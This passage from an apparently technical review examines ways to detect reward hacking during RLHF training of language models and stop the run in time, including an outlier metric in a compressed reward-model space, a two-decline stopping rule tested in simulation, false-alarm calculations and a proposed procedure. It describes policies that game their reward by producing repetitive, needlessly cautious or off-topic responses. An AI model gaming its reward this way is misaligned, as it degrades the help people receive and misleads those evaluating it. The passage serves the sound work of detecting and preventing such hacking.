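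The method then converts the distance into a p-value, the probability that a response from the supervised model would be at least that far from the mean. If the supervised vectors follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, $d^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with 128 degrees of freedom. It averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time, so a response with $d^2$ above 168 has a p-value below 0.01 and counts as an outlier. MOP is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers.

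By this definition, the supervised model should have a MOP of about 1%. This baseline is probably higher in practice, because the team discards the model's more extreme responses before estimating the distribution, which makes the rest fit a normal distribution better. It is therefore better to measure the baseline on fresh responses from the supervised model.

The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic, and these responses lay consistently further from the mean than normal ones. During training, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Simpler measures of distance did not separate hacked responses from normal ones, and in an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were often not hacked. Using MOP therefore requires training InfoRM, even if PPO uses a different reward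 model, but calculating MOP afterwards takes little compute.

In the early-stopping experiment, the team trained Llama2-7B with a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On two sets of test prompts, the stopped model had a substantially higher win rate than the model from the full run. It also beat a model trained with a KL penalty, for which the team had chosen the best of eight coefficients between 0.0001 and 1. The paper presents these results as a chart. It gives no MOP threshold for stopping, so another team can't copy the rule exactly. The experiment also doesn't compare MOP with choosing the checkpoint that has the highest measured win rate.

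MOP's main weakness is that it can flag good changes as well as bad ones, and RLHF is supposed to change responses. Suppose training shifts the policy's responses by half a standard deviation in each of 128 independent directions. Their average squared distance rises from 128 to 160, and about a third of them become outliers. The result is the same even if the shift is an improvement. InfoRM's compression should help by removing differences that don't affect preferences, but it should also keep any large change in helpfulness, because that affects preferences.

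The paper also proposes adding the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty. This may be a good way to prevent hacking, but it makes MOP less useful as a signal for the same run, because the policy is then trained directly to keep the distance low.

### Two declines in a row

Tracking win rate requires no special reward model, but a team must still decide how large or persistent a fall should stop the run. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when the score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row, then keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for platforms that train many customers' models on shared processors, where stopping a failing run frees capacity for others.

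The paper tests the two-decline rule in a simulator with 200 training jobs, about 80% of them RLHF. The rule caught 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 1.5% of healthy RLHF runs, but the denominator seems to include other kinds of fine-tuning. The paper lists a false-positive rate of only 64.5% for stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point, which should be 100% if only healthy RLHF runs were counted. Among those runs alone, the two-decline rule's rate is about 2.3%, which is still low.

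The simulator's curves make the problem fairly easy. In a hacking run, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then drops by 0.10 to 0.30. In a healthy run, it keeps rising to the end, apart from noise. No simulated RLHF run reaches a peak and holds that score, though holding it is what PAR is meant to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also used the simulator to compare the rule with one that stops when the training loss levels off. The loss-based rule caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs, but they had made the loss level off at similar times in hacking and healthy runs, so the result follows from their assumption and provides little evidence about plateaus in real training.

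Their variations on the rule are more informative. With noise of 0.03 in each score, about the noise in a win rate measured on 256 prompts, 96.6% of the stopped runs were hacking. With noise of 0.12, this fell to 81.1%, and the rule missed 30% of the hacking runs. Testing after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, testing after every 15% saved 10%, and testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. When the rule required four declines instead of two, it almost never stopped a run, because at the default spacing of 15% only three or four tests follow the peak.

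Zhang and colleagues say that replaying real training logs is the main validation still missing. The rule as written could miss the collapse in at least one real run. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with A2C on the raw reward, the win rate fell from about 50% to zero between roughly steps 3,400 and 3,800. The run covered about 4,300 training examples, so tests at every tenth of the run could have recorded 50%, 0% and 0%. Those scores contain only one decline, which isn't enough to trigger the rule, and a score of zero can't fall any further.

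### False alarms and late stops

The missing case in the simulator, a run whose quality has levelled off, is easy to work out. Suppose true quality is constant and ten checkpoint scores differ only through independent noise. All orderings of the ten scores are then equally likely, if we ignore ties. The two-decline rule stops the run unless the ordering contains no three successive scores that fall each time. Of the 3,628,800 possible orderings, 822,041 have this property, so the probability of a false alarm is

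$$1-\frac{822{,}041}{3{,}628{,}800} \approx 77\%.$$

Any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order, and ten scores contain eight such triples, so a false alarm is more likely than not. The probability is 52% with six scores, which is about how many the simulator's default spacing gives, and 97% with twenty. If the simulator's healthy runs had been flat, the rule would have stopped about half of them.

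When quality is flat, larger tests do not prevent false alarms, because they make the declines in score smaller but the rule counts a decline of any size. Requiring three declines in a row reduces the false-alarm rate for ten scores to 23%, but it also delays the stop when quality really is falling.

Requiring a minimum fall from the first score to the third works better. For three scores with equal, normally distributed noise, the highest exceeds the lowest by more than 3.31 standard errors only 5% of the time. The scores are also in falling order in a sixth of those cases, or 0.8% of the time, so the false-alarm rate over the eight triples is at most about 7%. With a win rate near 70%, 3.31 standard errors is 9.5 points on 256 prompts and 4.7 points on 1,024, so under this rule a larger test detects smaller declines.

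The number of test prompts matters when the win rate falls slowly. In the plain GRPO run on Llama3.1-8B, it fell 16 points over about 2,500 steps. With tests at every tenth of the run, the drop is about 5.5 points over every two intervals, which is too little to trigger the rule with 256 prompts but just enough with 1,024.

The cost of a mistake depends on the width of the window. Consider two runs with these true win rates:

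| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide window | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Narrow window | 60% | 70% | 58% | 35% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the run with the wide window, a false alarm at the fourth checkpoint or later does no harm, because every model from the second onward is equally good. In the other run, the two-decline rule stops training at the fourth checkpoint even if the scores contain no noise. By then, a team that kept only its latest model has lost 35 points, while a team that saved every checkpoint can go back to the second and has lost only some training time.

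Saved checkpoints don't help if none of them lies in the window. Suppose the team saves and tests only the odd-numbered checkpoints. In the narrow case, the 70% model wasn't saved and the best remaining model wins 60%, while in the wide case the team still has a 70% model. A wider window is therefore useful even if the peak is no higher, because a team can test less often and tolerate a late stop or a rule that sometimes stops too soon. Doubling the window's width halves the number of tests needed to be sure of hitting it, and each test takes 512 judgements.

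### A procedure

The steps below combine these results. Most of the evidence for them comes from simulation or calculation, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Take one pilot run well past its peak, with frequent tests, and measure how long the win rate stays within the chosen tolerance. Gao and colleagues' gold-model runs show that such a window exists, but nobody seems to have measured how well one run's window predicts the next.

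2. Space the checkpoints at no more than half the width of the pilot's window, so that at least two fall inside it, and save them all. Zhang and colleagues' simulations support frequent testing. The half-width rule is untested.

3. Choose the number of prompts from the smallest fall worth detecting. For a win rate $p$ and a fall of $\tau$, the minimum-fall rule needs about $p(1-p)(3.31/\tau)^2$ prompts. At a win rate of 70%, that is about 920 prompts for a fall of 5 points and 230 for a fall of 10. Using the same prompts every time reduces the noise in the comparison, so somewhat fewer may do. This step rests on calculation alone.

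4. Stop when the score has failed to rise at two successive tests and has fallen by at least $\tau$ in total. Counting a repeated score as a failure to rise covers the collapse to zero. Stop at once after a single fall of 20 points, which is about five standard errors of the difference on 256 prompts. The two-decline rule has passed a test in simulation, but these additions are untested.

5. Between tests, watch response length, KL distance and the untransformed proxy reward, along with MOP if InfoRM is available. Treat a sudden change as a reason to test early, and stop only if the win rate confirms it. MOP has improved real runs as a stopping signal by itself. The other signals are untested in this role.

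6. Retest the best two or three checkpoints on fresh prompts, including some that test harmlessness, and have people read a sample of the responses. The fresh prompts show whether a checkpoint scored well only by luck. Fu and colleagues' human check supports the judge's average under PAR, but not yet its verdicts on hacked text.
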